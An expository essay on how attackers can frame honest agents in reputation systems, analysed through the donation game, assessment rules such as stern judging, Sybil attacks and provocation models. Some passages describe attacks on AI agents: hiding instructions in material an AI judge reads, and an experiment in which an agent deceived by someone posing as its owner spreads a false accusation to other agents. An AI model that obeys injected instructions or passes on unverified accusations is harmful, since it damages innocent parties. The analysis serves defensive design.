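# Framing and provocation attacks that make honest agents look like defectors

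## What it means to frame an agent

A reputation system records how its participants have behaved so that strangers can decide whom to trust. Online marketplaces depend on such records, and engineers have proposed using them to exclude members of file-sharing networks who download without sharing. In January 2026, a public registry of this kind opened for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on someone's behalf. These agents now trade with other programs whose owners they have no information about.

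An attacker frames an honest agent by causing anyone who reads the record of its behavior to conclude that it cheated. The agent then loses the trust of parties it has never dealt with, and may never learn why.

### The donation game and its judge

Theorists study reputation with a simple model called the donation game. Two agents meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or it can keep its money. Both then move on to new partners. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that natural selection can favour helping in this game even if the same two individuals never meet again, provided that helpers direct their help to those who have helped others. They call this mechanism indirect reciprocity, and in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* (2005) they summarise it as "I help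 you and somebody else helps me". *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that the model has stayed popular because it removes repayment between the same two parties and leaves only the question of how an onlooker should change its opinion of a donor after seeing one action.

Four participants are enough to show what can go wrong. A is an honest agent, M is the attacker, and B is an uninvolved third agent. J is the judge, which assigns each agent's reputation based on the evidence about it. The judge can be a fixed rule, a formula, a person or an AI model. Under the norm in force, a donor helps any recipient in good standing and may refuse one in bad standing.

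Let *c* be 1 and *b* be 5. A pays 1 to B, who is in good standing, and B receives 5. J marks A good. In the next round, a donor who has never dealt with A looks up the mark and pays 1, and A receives 5. A gains 4 over the two rounds. If A had refused B, J would have marked A bad, the next donor would have kept its money, and A would have ended with 0.

Now suppose M gets J to mark A bad although A helped B. A has lost 1 by helping and receives nothing, so it ends at −1, which is worse than a real defector's result. Framing also harms more than its victim, because the risk of being framed lowers the expected return from helping. If J wrongly marks helpful donors bad with probability *p*, helping is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *c* over the two rounds, and it beats refusing only while *p* is below 1 − *c*/*b*. With the numbers above, that limit is 80 per cent, but with a benefit of 1.25 instead of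 5 it is only 20 per cent.

The ratio *c*/*b* also matters when the game has no final round. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed this version in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, with agents who value each later round at a fraction γ of the one before. If only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse every time. If everyone sees every action, or if the recipient truthfully announces what the donor did, cooperation can hold as long as γ is at least *c*/*b*. Cooperation among strangers therefore depends entirely on information about third parties, which M sets out to corrupt.

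Game theorists call every refusal to donate a defection, even when it is a "justified defection". Here a defection is a breach of the norm, so A does not defect when it refuses to donate to an agent in bad standing.

### Three conditions, and some cases to test them

M frames A when all of the following hold:

1. A kept the norm in force.
2. J records a defection by A.
3. M deliberately caused the difference between what A did and what J recorded.

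Suppose A helps B, but the confirmation goes missing and J mistakenly marks A bad. This is a false conviction, and A loses as much as it would if M had attacked it, but nobody has framed A because the third condition is not met. The distinction matters for the remedy because accidental errors affect everyone and tend to average out over a long record, whereas an attacker chooses the victim and the moment and can repeat the attack. The two cases are harder to separate if M knows that confirmations go missing at busy hours and steers A's dealings into those hours. M has then framed A, even though J's mistake is as innocent as before.

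Suppose A did refuse to help B, who was in good standing, and M tells everyone, out of spite or because it wants A's customers. M's report is malicious, but it isn't framing, because A did break the norm. A report can still frame A when every word is true, if it leaves out something important. Suppose M reports that A refused to help it, but omits that M had cheated A and was in bad repute at the time. J then records a breach even though A kept the norm.

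J may be unable to tell these cases apart. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru observe in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that when a group behaves well except in its complaints about one participant, those complaints can look just like deserved ones. The three conditions describe what happened, but J can't use them as a test because J sees only evidence about whether A kept the norm.

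The third case is an agent that really did defect once, under pressure. M threatens A or floods it with urgent demands until A cheats B. This resembles entrapment more than framing. *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?* lists the conditions of legal entrapment: a law enforcement agent plans for the target to commit a criminal act, procures the act by solicitation, persuasion or incitement, and intends the act to be traceable to the target. M may deserve more of the blame than A, and a fair record would mention the pressure, but an entry that A defected is correct.

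Whether a provoked act counts as defection depends on the norm. Suppose M cheats A. If A responds by refusing to help M, the norm permits this, and a verdict of defection is false. If A responds by cheating B, the verdict is true. Norms are often vague about how much retaliation is too much.

The definition also applies to each act separately. An agent that has defected once can still be framed if M invents a second defection. Such an agent is probably easier to frame, because the invented defection fits what J already believes.

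### From the event to the verdict

Several steps lie between what A does and what J concludes, and M can interfere at most of them. Zhu and colleagues divide the participants into an actor, a witness who sees the act, and an audience that hears about it only from the witness. The steps are clearer if we also separate what somebody stores from what J later gets to read.

| Stage | If nobody interferes | How M can interfere |
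|---|---|---|
| The event | A helps B | Provocation: M harms or threatens A so that A's response will count as a defection |
| What witnesses observe | B sees the help arrive | Staging: M arranges the scene so that innocent conduct looks like a refusal |
| What enters the record | B reports "A helped" | False reports: M lies about A, or forges or alters an entry |
| What J receives | The entry and its background | Missing context: M cuts away whatever explains A's act |
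| How J judges | J marks A good | M relies on J's habits of judgement |

The four routes leave different traces. A false report contains an untrue statement, so a signature or a receipt might expose it. Provocation and missing context need no untrue statement, so a judge that checked every entry for accuracy in the everyday sense would not catch them. (In distributed computing, accuracy has a stricter meaning, which is that no correct participant ever convicts another correct one.) In a staged scene, the witness may be sincere.

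Sincere carriers can also help spread false reports. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher posed as the owner of an AI agent named Ash and told it about an invented emergency, in which someone named "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and others. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The name's reputation among the agents suffered. The target was not an agent with a record of its own, but the same method applies to one that has a record. M never has to address J, because others will pass the accusation on in good faith.

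Context can also disappear without any attacker. The registry that opened in January 2026 runs on public blockchains and follows a protocol called ERC-8004. For each review, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), it stores a score, two free-form tags and a flag for whether the reviewer has withdrawn the review. The transaction also includes a link to a file where the reviewer can describe the task and attach proof of payment, but the contract does not store the link. A program that reads only the stored values gets a score with almost no explanation. When work is subcontracted, the client may see even less. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the agent in the middle monitor the subcontractor and send a signed summary up the chain, so the client's view of the subcontractor would depend on how well and how honestly the middle agent summarizes.

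At the last stage, J applies an assessment rule, which turns an observed action, with or without its context, into a good or bad reputation. Different judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 language models a set of 43,200 short cases to label good or bad. All but one broadly agreed that helping a recipient in good standing was good and refusing to help one was bad. The models disagreed about donors who refused to help a recipient in bad standing, which is what a provoked A does. If M can choose the judge, it may therefore not need to tamper with the evidence.

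M could also attack the judge, for instance by hiding instructions in the material an AI judge reads. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists such attacks against AI critics that check finished work. Whoever controls J can get any verdict, including one that frames an honest agent, so preventing this requires securing the judge, even if the record is flawless.

### Self-promotion, whitewashing and Sybil attacks

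Hoffman and colleagues sort attacks on reputation systems by their goal. Slandering, in which attackers report false data to lower somebody's reputation, is the closest to framing, but it covers only false reports and none of the other three routes. In self-promotion, M raises its own score and leaves A's unchanged. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad reputation and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities and passes them off as independent. This is mainly a means to other attacks, since the same false identities can praise M or accuse A.

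Such crowds already exist on the ERC-8004 registry. Xiong and colleagues followed it on three blockchains until 13 May 2026 and flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum as coordinated Sybil identities, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base. The registry blocks an agent's owner from reviewing that agent, but an owner who can open another account can easily get around this. Those shares include reviewers who may be promoting a friend's agent as well as those attacking a rival's, so the price of manipulation is more telling for framing. The median cost of making or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

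A system that refuses all negative reports and counts only good deeds is immune to slander, as Hoffman and colleagues confirm, but nobody in it can warn others about a participant that is falsely promoting itself. A formula that counts only bad deeds rates a newcomer as highly as someone with years of honest dealing, so participants can whitewash a bad record without penalty by rejoining under a new identity.

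Preventing false identities would make framing harder, but it would also make a false conviction more damaging. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified human principal, with at most one root credential per person, so that others can recognise when many endorsements come from one source. M could then no longer use a crowd of false identities or easily return under a new name. But A couldn't return under a new name either. At present, a falsely convicted honest agent can abandon its name and start again, though it loses its good history. With permanent identities, the damage would last unless somebody could reverse the verdict.

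### What the attacker gains

In the bare donation game, M earns nothing directly from A's exclusion, because donors keep the help they withhold from A. M does have a motive to exclude A when the two compete for the same work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes "reputation sabotage", in which a client gives a competitor's agent valid tasks and then falsely reports that it failed, until the agent drops out of the market. Similarly, *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) found that when one of three agents followed a destructive strategy and talked mostly about its enemies, both of the others ran a high risk of ending up with no reputation.

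Automatic penalties would give M more to gain from framing A. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends cancelling an agent's active permissions along the whole chain of delegation as soon as its reputation score suddenly drops. This is sensible when an agent has gone wrong, but it would also let M stop A in the middle of a job with a well-timed burst of complaints, before anyone had looked into them.

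Framing doesn't always benefit the attackers. Zhu and colleagues placed two colluders among language-model agents. The colluders always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. This is encouraging, but the attack was clumsy, because cheating everyone gave each victim a first-hand reason to disbelieve the colluders. An M that deals fairly with everybody and lies only about A would be a harder test. The honest agents' average can also be high even when one of them does very badly.

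Sometimes M aims to create general distrust. *Attacks and Defences*, a chapter of an online textbook on trust, describes an attacker that treats one group well and another badly. The second group complains truthfully, but its complaints contradict the first group's experience, so the honest witnesses look like liars and the first group stops believing anything they say. This loss of trust could last, because universal refusal remains an equilibrium in the game Zhu and colleagues analysed, even when everyone can gossip.

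M can also use framing to excuse its own defection. The same textbook chapter gives a simple version, in which M cheats someone and then has a crowd of false identities vote the victim down so that the victim's complaint carries no weight. In the donation game, M would damage its own reputation by refusing to help an A in good standing. Once J has marked A bad, M can refuse, keep its 1 and remain in good standing every time the two meet. This works only if J takes the recipient's standing into account. Under a cruder rule that counts every refusal against the donor, neither M nor A can use the other's bad standing as an excuse. If M cheats A and A then refuses to help M, J marks A bad even though nobody has lied.

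## Judgement rules that punish justified refusals

M can exploit such a rule by openly earning a bad reputation and then asking A for help. Whether A loses its good mark by refusing depends on J's assessment rule.

Theorists sort these rules by the information they require. A first-order rule depends only on whether the donor helped. A second-order rule also depends on whether the recipient was in good standing, and a third-order rule adds the donor's standing before the act. The four rules below differ only when the recipient is in bad standing.

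| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

In image scoring, as Nowak and Sigmund studied it in 1998, every agent has a running total that rises by one point when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. Many later models keep only the latest act, as the table does. Simple standing derives from a 1986 proposal by Robert Sugden. As Milinski (2016) describes it in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help somebody who has it. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named the third rule, stern judging, in *Stern-Judging*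 after it emerged from their model of natural selection. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since a donor always has exactly one act that earns a good mark. Shunning is the harshest of the four, because a donor who meets a bad recipient earns a bad mark whether it helps or refuses.

### A request from a known defector

Suppose everyone sees every act and applies the same rule. M refuses B, who is in good standing, so M becomes bad under all four rules. M then asks A, who is good, for help. A donor still loses 1 by helping, and the recipient gains 5. The next donor helps A only if A's mark is good. The table gives A's total over the two rounds.

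| Assessment rule | A refuses M | A helps M |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 (marked bad) | 4 (marked good) |
| Simple standing | 5 (marked good) | 4 (marked good) |
| Stern judging | 5 (marked good) | −1 (marked bad) |
| Shunning | 0 (marked bad) | −1 (marked bad) |

Under image scoring, A does best by helping M. M gains either way, because it collects 5 from an agent that knows M is a defector or ruins a rival's reputation. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this a dilemma of image scores, since withholding help from low scorers harms a donor's own reputation, while helping them erodes cooperation. Under shunning, A loses its good mark whatever it does, and can only save the payoff it would lose by helping. A loses its good mark under stern judging only if it helps M, and never under simple standing.

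A bad mark for refusing M counts as framing, because M arranged the encounter to produce it. Stern judging, which gives A a bad mark for helping M, is a less clear case. If the norm only permits donors to refuse a bad recipient, that mark is false. But some communities might forbid helping defectors at all, and there A would have broken the norm by helping M.

The attack leaves M 4 worse off than if it had behaved well, because it saved 1 by refusing B but gave up the 5 it would have received from A. A also loses 4 compared with a round in which it met a good recipient, so a rival with only one identity loses as much as A does. But M can avoid this loss by using a second identity that nobody would have helped anyway. It can spoil that identity's reputation and then use it to ask one honest agent after another for help.

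A running total gives A some protection. Milinski's example of a cooperative person has a score of +15, and an agent with that score could refuse M fourteen times and still have a positive score. In *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (2015), Sigmund credits Berger with showing that a tolerant version of scoring can sustain cooperation if judges sample two past acts and forgive a single refusal. Both remedies favour agents with long, clean records. A newcomer lacks that protection, and M can erode an established agent's by asking more often.

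The damage also spreads beyond A. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) explains that under image scoring an agent that refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, and then those who refuse that agent become bad too. Sigmund gives an equation for the long-run result. Let *h* be the share of agents with a good mark and ε the chance that an intended act of help fails. If everyone helps only good recipients, a share (1 − ε)*h* of donors help, and only they get a good mark. A steady state needs (1 − ε)*h* = *h*, which holds only when *h* is zero. With one failure in a hundred, the share of good marks would fall from 100 to about 37 per cent by the time everyone had made a hundred decisions. M can start this spread without any accidental failure, because every refusal it provokes starts another chain of bad marks.

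Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring when errors occur, but that a standing strategy remains stable. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*, reached a result more favourable to simple reputations. In their model, each individual's social network evolves over time, and a stable mixture of discriminating donors and donors who help everyone can keep defectors out. Donors who help everyone always have good marks, apart from accidents, so A can restore its own mark by helping one of them. Image scoring may therefore survive in a population with enough unconditional helpers, but A still loses any help it is refused while its mark is bad.

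### Rules that excuse the refusal

A third-order rule judges a donor by whether they helped or refused, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the donor was already good or bad. That makes eight situations with two possible verdicts in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all of them and found eight, known as the leading eight, that can sustain cooperation despite errors when everyone agrees on each person's reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since characterised all the stable norms for shared reputations, and its conditions reproduce the eight.

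Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, list what the eight have in common:

1. A good donor that helps a good recipient stays good.
2. Any donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
3. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good.
4. A bad donor that helps a good recipient becomes good.

Image scoring and shunning each satisfy every condition except the third, which is also the one that protects A from M's request. At least when reputations are shared, a community therefore already has to excuse justified refusals to keep cooperation stable, so it doesn't have to give anything up to protect honest agents from this attack.

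Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among the eight. The other six differ from them in the three situations that the shared conditions leave open: a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing a bad recipient. The last two matter if A has already been wrongly marked bad when M approaches. Under simple standing and stern judging, A regains its good mark by refusing M, without giving anything up. Sigmund finds this feature rather odd, and a real defector can abuse it by refusing another defector to clear its own name.

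Four of the eight rules remove this loophole by keeping a bad donor bad when it refuses a bad recipient. Under two of them, A can regain its good standing by helping M, so M can get help from a falsely convicted agent that wants to clear its record. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) lists the other two as Staying and Judging. Under these, nothing A does towards M restores its good standing, and A has to wait until somebody in good standing asks for help. If M could keep A busy with requests, M could prolong the effect of an earlier false conviction indefinitely.

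The Staying norm nevertheless gives an agent with a good reputation a simple defence. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed it in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under this norm, observers make no new assessment when the recipient has a bad reputation, so the donor's reputation stays the same whether it helps or refuses. M's request then has no effect on A's record.

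Another defence is to let agents choose whom they help. The attack depends on M being able to put A in a position where doing nothing counts as a refusal. If A can choose, it can pass over M and build its reputation by helping somebody else. In Roberts's model, donors can give to anyone in their group or to nobody, and cooperation is almost at its maximum, whereas image scoring with random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection. A marketplace could get some of this benefit by recording how agents perform the jobs they accept but not the requests they decline, although it would then also miss agents that unfairly turn good clients away.

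### When observers disagree about M

So far everyone has agreed that M is bad. In practice observers see different events and make different mistakes, so each may hold its own opinion, which theorists call private assessment. M can split opinion by treating half the community well and cheating the other half. Uchida and Sasaki point out that false rumours that reach people individually can also make their opinions diverge.

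Let *g* be the share of observers who think M is good, and suppose every observer sees what A does when M asks for help. The first table in this section determines how many of them think well of A afterwards.

| Assessment rule | Share marking A good if it helps M | Share marking A good if it refuses M |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | everyone | nobody |
| Simple standing | everyone | 1 − *g* |
| Stern judging | *g* | 1 − *g* |
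| Shunning | *g* | nobody |

When *g* is one half, half the observers condemn A under stern judging whether it helps M or refuses. Those who think M is good condemn A for refusing, and those who think M is bad condemn A for helping. Each of these observers applies the rule correctly and would have followed it in A's place. Under simple standing, half the observers still condemn A for refusing, but none condemn it for helping.

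Under simple standing, A can keep its reputation by giving up *c* to help M, even though it knows M is a defector. If the next donor is one of these observers chosen at random, A can expect 5 − 1 = 4 from helping M and 5 × (1 − *g*) from refusing. Helping is better whenever *g* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 20 per cent here. M can therefore cheat most of the community and still get A's help, provided that slightly more than a fifth of the observers think well of it. A also keeps its reputation by helping M under image scoring when everyone knows M is bad.

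Under stern judging, M can't get A to help as easily, but it can do A more damage. If a fraction *g* of observers think M is good, A expects 5*g* − 1 from helping and 5 × (1 − *g*) from refusing. M minimises the better of the two by making them equal, which happens when *g* is 60 per cent. A then expects only 2, compared with 5 when everyone knows that M is bad.

Disagreement about the rule has a similar effect even if everyone agrees about M. A judge that uses image scoring condemns A for refusing, while a judge that uses stern judging condemns A for helping. The language models that Pires and colleagues tested disagreed about refusals to help bad recipients, so an agent judged by several AIs may be unable to satisfy them all.

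The disagreement spreads beyond A. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates this with three people who start with good opinions of each other. The second person helps the first, but the third mistakenly concludes that the second is bad. The third then refuses to help the second, and the other two, who think the second is good, conclude that the third is bad. One honest mistake has given the third person a defector's reputation. An attacker could cause that mistake on purpose. M would only have to deceive its chosen victim once, and the victim's sincere refusal to help would then damage the victim's own reputation, without M saying anything against it.

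Stern judging cannot repair such a split. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 individuals who all began with good opinions of each other. Each observer saw 99 per cent of the interactions and misjudged one in a hundred. After 50 updates almost everyone still agreed about any given person, but after 5,000 the pattern of opinions was random. Their analysis shows that the proportion of good opinions always ends at one half, unless everyone sees everything and nobody ever misjudges. The proportion is then 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the fraction of intended acts of help that fail, or about 99 per cent if one in a hundred fails. A very small loss of information therefore makes an honest agent as likely to be seen as bad as good.

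Simple standing repairs disagreements because everyone approves of an act of help, whatever they think of the recipient. Sigmund estimates the result for observers who each see few interactions and whose opinions are therefore almost independent. The donor helps with probability (1 − ε)*h*, and every observer approves. If the donor refuses, an observer approves only if it thinks the recipient is bad, which has probability 1 − *h*. In a steady state:

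(1 − ε)*h* + [1 − (1 − ε)*h*](1 − *h*) = *h*

The solution is *h* = 1/(1 + √ε). When ε is 0.01, about 91 per cent of opinions are good, compared with 50 per cent under stern judging and none under image scoring. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also finds that the key factor in how quickly each of the leading eight recovers from one disagreement is its verdict on a good donor that helps a bad recipient. Approving of that act makes it safe for A to help M and helps observers return to agreement.

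Simple standing still has limits. Hilbe and colleagues found in evolutionary simulations that none of the leading eight sustained cooperation under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki got a better result by analytically comparing all 16 second-order rules in pairs. They found that simple standing could resist every rival within a certain range of benefit-to-cost ratios, while stern judging could not do so at any ratio. When observers misjudged one act in ten, simple standing was stable at a ratio of 3, but observers who used image scoring could spread at 1.1 or below, and observers who called everybody good could spread at 20 or above. The stable range widens as errors become rarer. M's deceptions add to the error rate, so a large enough campaign might push a community out of the range. However, the model assumes that errors are random and doesn't cover an attacker who chooses them.

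Le and Baek defend Judging, one of the strict rules that do badly when opinions are private. In their model, observers differ in how often they make mistakes, and Judging heavily punishes those who make many. They count this as protection against careless observers. But the rule would also further penalise an honest agent that M has deceived about its neighbours, since other observers can't tell whether the agent's bad judgements come from carelessness or from M's lies.

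### Whether people excuse a justified refusal

These models derive the consequences of an assumed rule. Two experiments tested which rule people actually use, and their results differed.

In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested what amounts to M's attack in a laboratory, using 23 groups of seven. In each group, one member had secret instructions to refuse every request for help, while the other six played normally for 16 rounds. Anyone using image scoring or standing would refuse to help this "NO-player". The researchers then looked at how the group treated those who had refused. They should lose help under image scoring but suffer no penalty under standing, because their refusals were justified.

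Players who refused the NO-player lost help almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. In 12 of the groups, players received information about their partner's own decisions and about their partner's previous partners. In the other 11, they received information only about the partner's own decisions. The extra information made no obvious difference, which Milinski thinks may be because all the players had watched all the previous interactions anyway. The players who refused the NO-player also became more generous to everyone else. They probably foresaw the penalty and gave more to offset it, since they would have had no reason to do so if they had expected the group to excuse them. M's request may therefore leave an honest agent worse off even when its reputation survives.

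Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, made it much easier for players to take the background to a refusal into account. In their experiment, 160 subjects played in groups of ten for 100 rounds. A donor could give up 200 points so that the recipient gained 250, and 300 points were worth one euro. The donor always saw the recipient's three latest decisions in random order. In 12 of the 16 groups, the donor could also click on one of these decisions to see the record of the person the recipient had helped or refused, as the recipient had seen it when deciding. Clicking was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

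The subjects mostly asked for information about refusals, which accounted for 62.5 per cent of the requests when the information was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost something. People who looked into a refusal excused it when it was justified. The regression by Swakman and colleagues implies that the odds of a donor helping were about 16 times higher if the recipient had refused somebody who had refused three times out of three than if the recipient had refused somebody who had helped three times out of three.

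Many subjects didn't look at the background information, and the largest group based their decisions only on the recipient's own record. They helped 4 per cent of the time when it showed three refusals and 81 per cent when it showed three acts of help. A substantial minority sought out the background and responded to it, and all but one of these responded to the background of refusals. Overall helping rates were 60 per cent when background information was free, 51 per cent when it cost something and 48 per cent when it was unavailable, but these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that some people excuse justified refusals than that doing so benefits the community as a whole.

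The results may differ largely because the two designs demanded different amounts of work from subjects. Milinski's subjects in the 2001 study had to remember who had refused whom over many rounds and apply that history to a new case, which the researchers suspected would demand too much working memory. In the later experiment, the screen showed the relevant facts about one chosen decision when the donor needed them. The two analyses also measured different things. Milinski and colleagues compared average treatment in a group with the predictions of each rule, and an average can fail to reveal a minority who excuse justified refusals. Swakman and colleagues fitted each subject's behaviour separately, and they observed the effect of background information only in donors who had chosen to ask for it. Both results are consistent with a population in which many people judge by the refusal alone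 and some will excuse it if the explanation is easy to find. M's attack would then work on the first group but not on the second.

### The information behind a fair verdict

Image scoring judges each decision only by whether the donor helped. Sigmund notes that eBay has supported a remarkably high level of honesty with a rule nearly as simple, which bases scores on customers' satisfaction regardless of the customers' own reputations.

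Under simple standing, a judge needs to know whether the recipient deserved help, and that may depend on a long history. Suppose A refused M, M's last act was to refuse C, and C's last act was to refuse D. If D was good, C's refusal was unjustified, so C was bad. M's refusal of C was then justified, which makes M good and A bad. If D was bad, all these verdicts reverse and A is good. A's reputation therefore depends on the standing of D, whom A may never have met. Milinski observes that a judge who is missing one link in this chain can't decide the case, whereas a score of +15 stays positive even if a few interactions are missing. He suspects that people settled on scoring for this reason, because they could apply it even though it is less precise.

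M can also falsify a link by persuading J that D was good, or more directly that C deserved to be refused. J will then convict A by applying a fair rule correctly to false information. Swakman and colleagues warn that background information is likely to be less reliable than information about the agent itself, because it concerns older events and more distant people and often arrives through gossip. If M can remove the background information, J sees only the refusal and has to judge it as it would under image scoring.

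A is probably still better off with simple standing. Under image scoring, M only needs a bad reputation and a request that A refuses, and a judge that checks the record will find no lies. Under simple standing, when everyone can see what M has done, M has to hide or misstate its past to make A's refusal look unjustified, and a signed record of that past could expose the lie.

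## Provoking an honest agent into retaliating

So far A has only withheld help from strangers. An agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly can also retaliate, and long relationships often depend on its readiness to do so. M can exploit that readiness by harming A and letting J record A's response as a defection. J is then correct that A acted, but mistakes a response to a breach of the norm for a breach.

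The attack works best on agents whose behaviour M can predict. Tit-for-tat, a famous strategy for repeated games, is easy to predict because a player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

### One provocation, three judges

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses the standard payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose A plays tit-for-tat, and M cooperates in every round except the third.

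| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's move | C | C | D | C | C | C | |
| A's move | C | C | C | D | C | C | |
| M's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 17 |

A judge that counts defections finds one by each player and gives both the same mark, so M has made a rival with a previously clean record look as bad as itself. M scored 1 point less than the 18 it would have had by cooperating throughout.

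A judge that checks who defected first blames M, but one that looks at only the last three rounds can see A's defection without M's. This happens only right after round 6, and M can time its complaint for that moment.

The more harshly A retaliates, the worse it looks when defections are counted. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a strategy called gradual, which answers the partner's first defection with one defection, the second with two and the third with three, and cooperates for two rounds after each punishment. If A plays gradual and M provokes it *n* times but otherwise cooperates, the record contains *n* defections by M and *n*(*n* + 1)/2 by A. After four provocations, M has defected 4 times and A 10 times. If A plays grim trigger, it defects for the rest of the match after M's first defection, so one move by M is enough to make A look like an unconditional defector.

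Asking who struck first is better, but M can evade this test by hurting A somewhere J keeps no record, for instance by withholding a payment outside the platform. A's retaliation is then the first offense J has on record. The question is also hard to answer once a conflict has gone on for many rounds. If M had switched to tit-for-tat after round 3, the two would have taken turns defecting forever, each copying the other's last move and averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A judge that arrived in round 50 would see the same behavior from both agents.

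### A provocateur outside the fight

M can set A and B against each other and get A's aggression on record without defecting itself. Baliga and Sjöström analyse this kind of provocation in political conflicts in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

In their model, two decision makers choose simultaneously between a hawkish and a dovish action. A third party, the "extremist", can do nothing except send a public message beforehand. Here A and B are the decision makers and M is the extremist. These are A's payoffs, and B's have the same form:

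| A's choice | If B is hawkish | If B is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| Dovish | −*d* | 0 |

The cost of aggression *c* differs between A and B, and neither knows the other's. The gain from being more aggressive than the opponent is *μ*, and *d* is the harm from being peaceful when the opponent is not. If A expects B to be hawkish with probability *p*, choosing the hawkish action instead of the dovish one is worth

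*μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*

to A. When *d* is larger than *μ*, A has more reason to be hawkish the more it fears that B will be. Economists call such actions strategic complements. When *d* is smaller than *μ*, fear of B makes A back down, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

In the first case, actions are strategic complements. A player is always hawkish if its cost is below *μ* and always dovish if its cost is above *d*. Moderates, whose costs fall between the two, do what they expect the other player to do. M learns A's cost but not B's. Everybody knows that M wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. M then sends its message, and A and B choose whether to be hawkish or dovish.

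A and B heed M's provocations, even though M is a known troublemaker, because M provokes selectively. It prefers B to stay calm, so it provokes only when doing so will tip A from dovish to hawkish. B therefore correctly takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish, and turns hawkish too unless its own cost is above *d*. A correctly foresees B's reaction and becomes hawkish out of fear.

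To illustrate the damage, let *μ* be 2 and *d* be 6, and let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 10. Without M, each player is hawkish when its cost is below the cutoff *x* that solves *x* = 2 + 4 × *x*/10, which is 3.33. Each is therefore hawkish one time in three, and both stay dovish 44 per cent of the time. With M, Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium conditions imply a provocation whenever A's cost lies between about 3.4 and 4.4, which happens one time in ten. A is then certain to be hawkish, and B is hawkish 60 per cent of the time. The overall chance that both stay dovish falls to 36 per cent. Part of the fall comes from the times when M is silent, because B can then infer that A is not an easily frightened moderate. Every type of A and B, including the hawks, would be better off without M.

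The attack fails with strategic substitutes. Any message that made B more hawkish would make A back down, which is the opposite of what M wants, so M would always send the calming message and nobody would learn anything from it. A provocateur therefore needs targets that become more aggressive when threatened.

Baliga and Sjöström also model a leader who looks weak if he lets a provocation pass, by giving B a bonus for responding aggressively. If the bonus exceeds *d* − *μ* and some technical conditions hold, no peaceful equilibrium remains after a provocation. Assessment rules that condemn leniency towards offenders, such as stern judging, could create such a bonus. In another extension, M doesn't know A's cost, and M's provocation can backfire by making B hawkish while A stays dovish. Provocation is most likely to benefit M where tension is already high.

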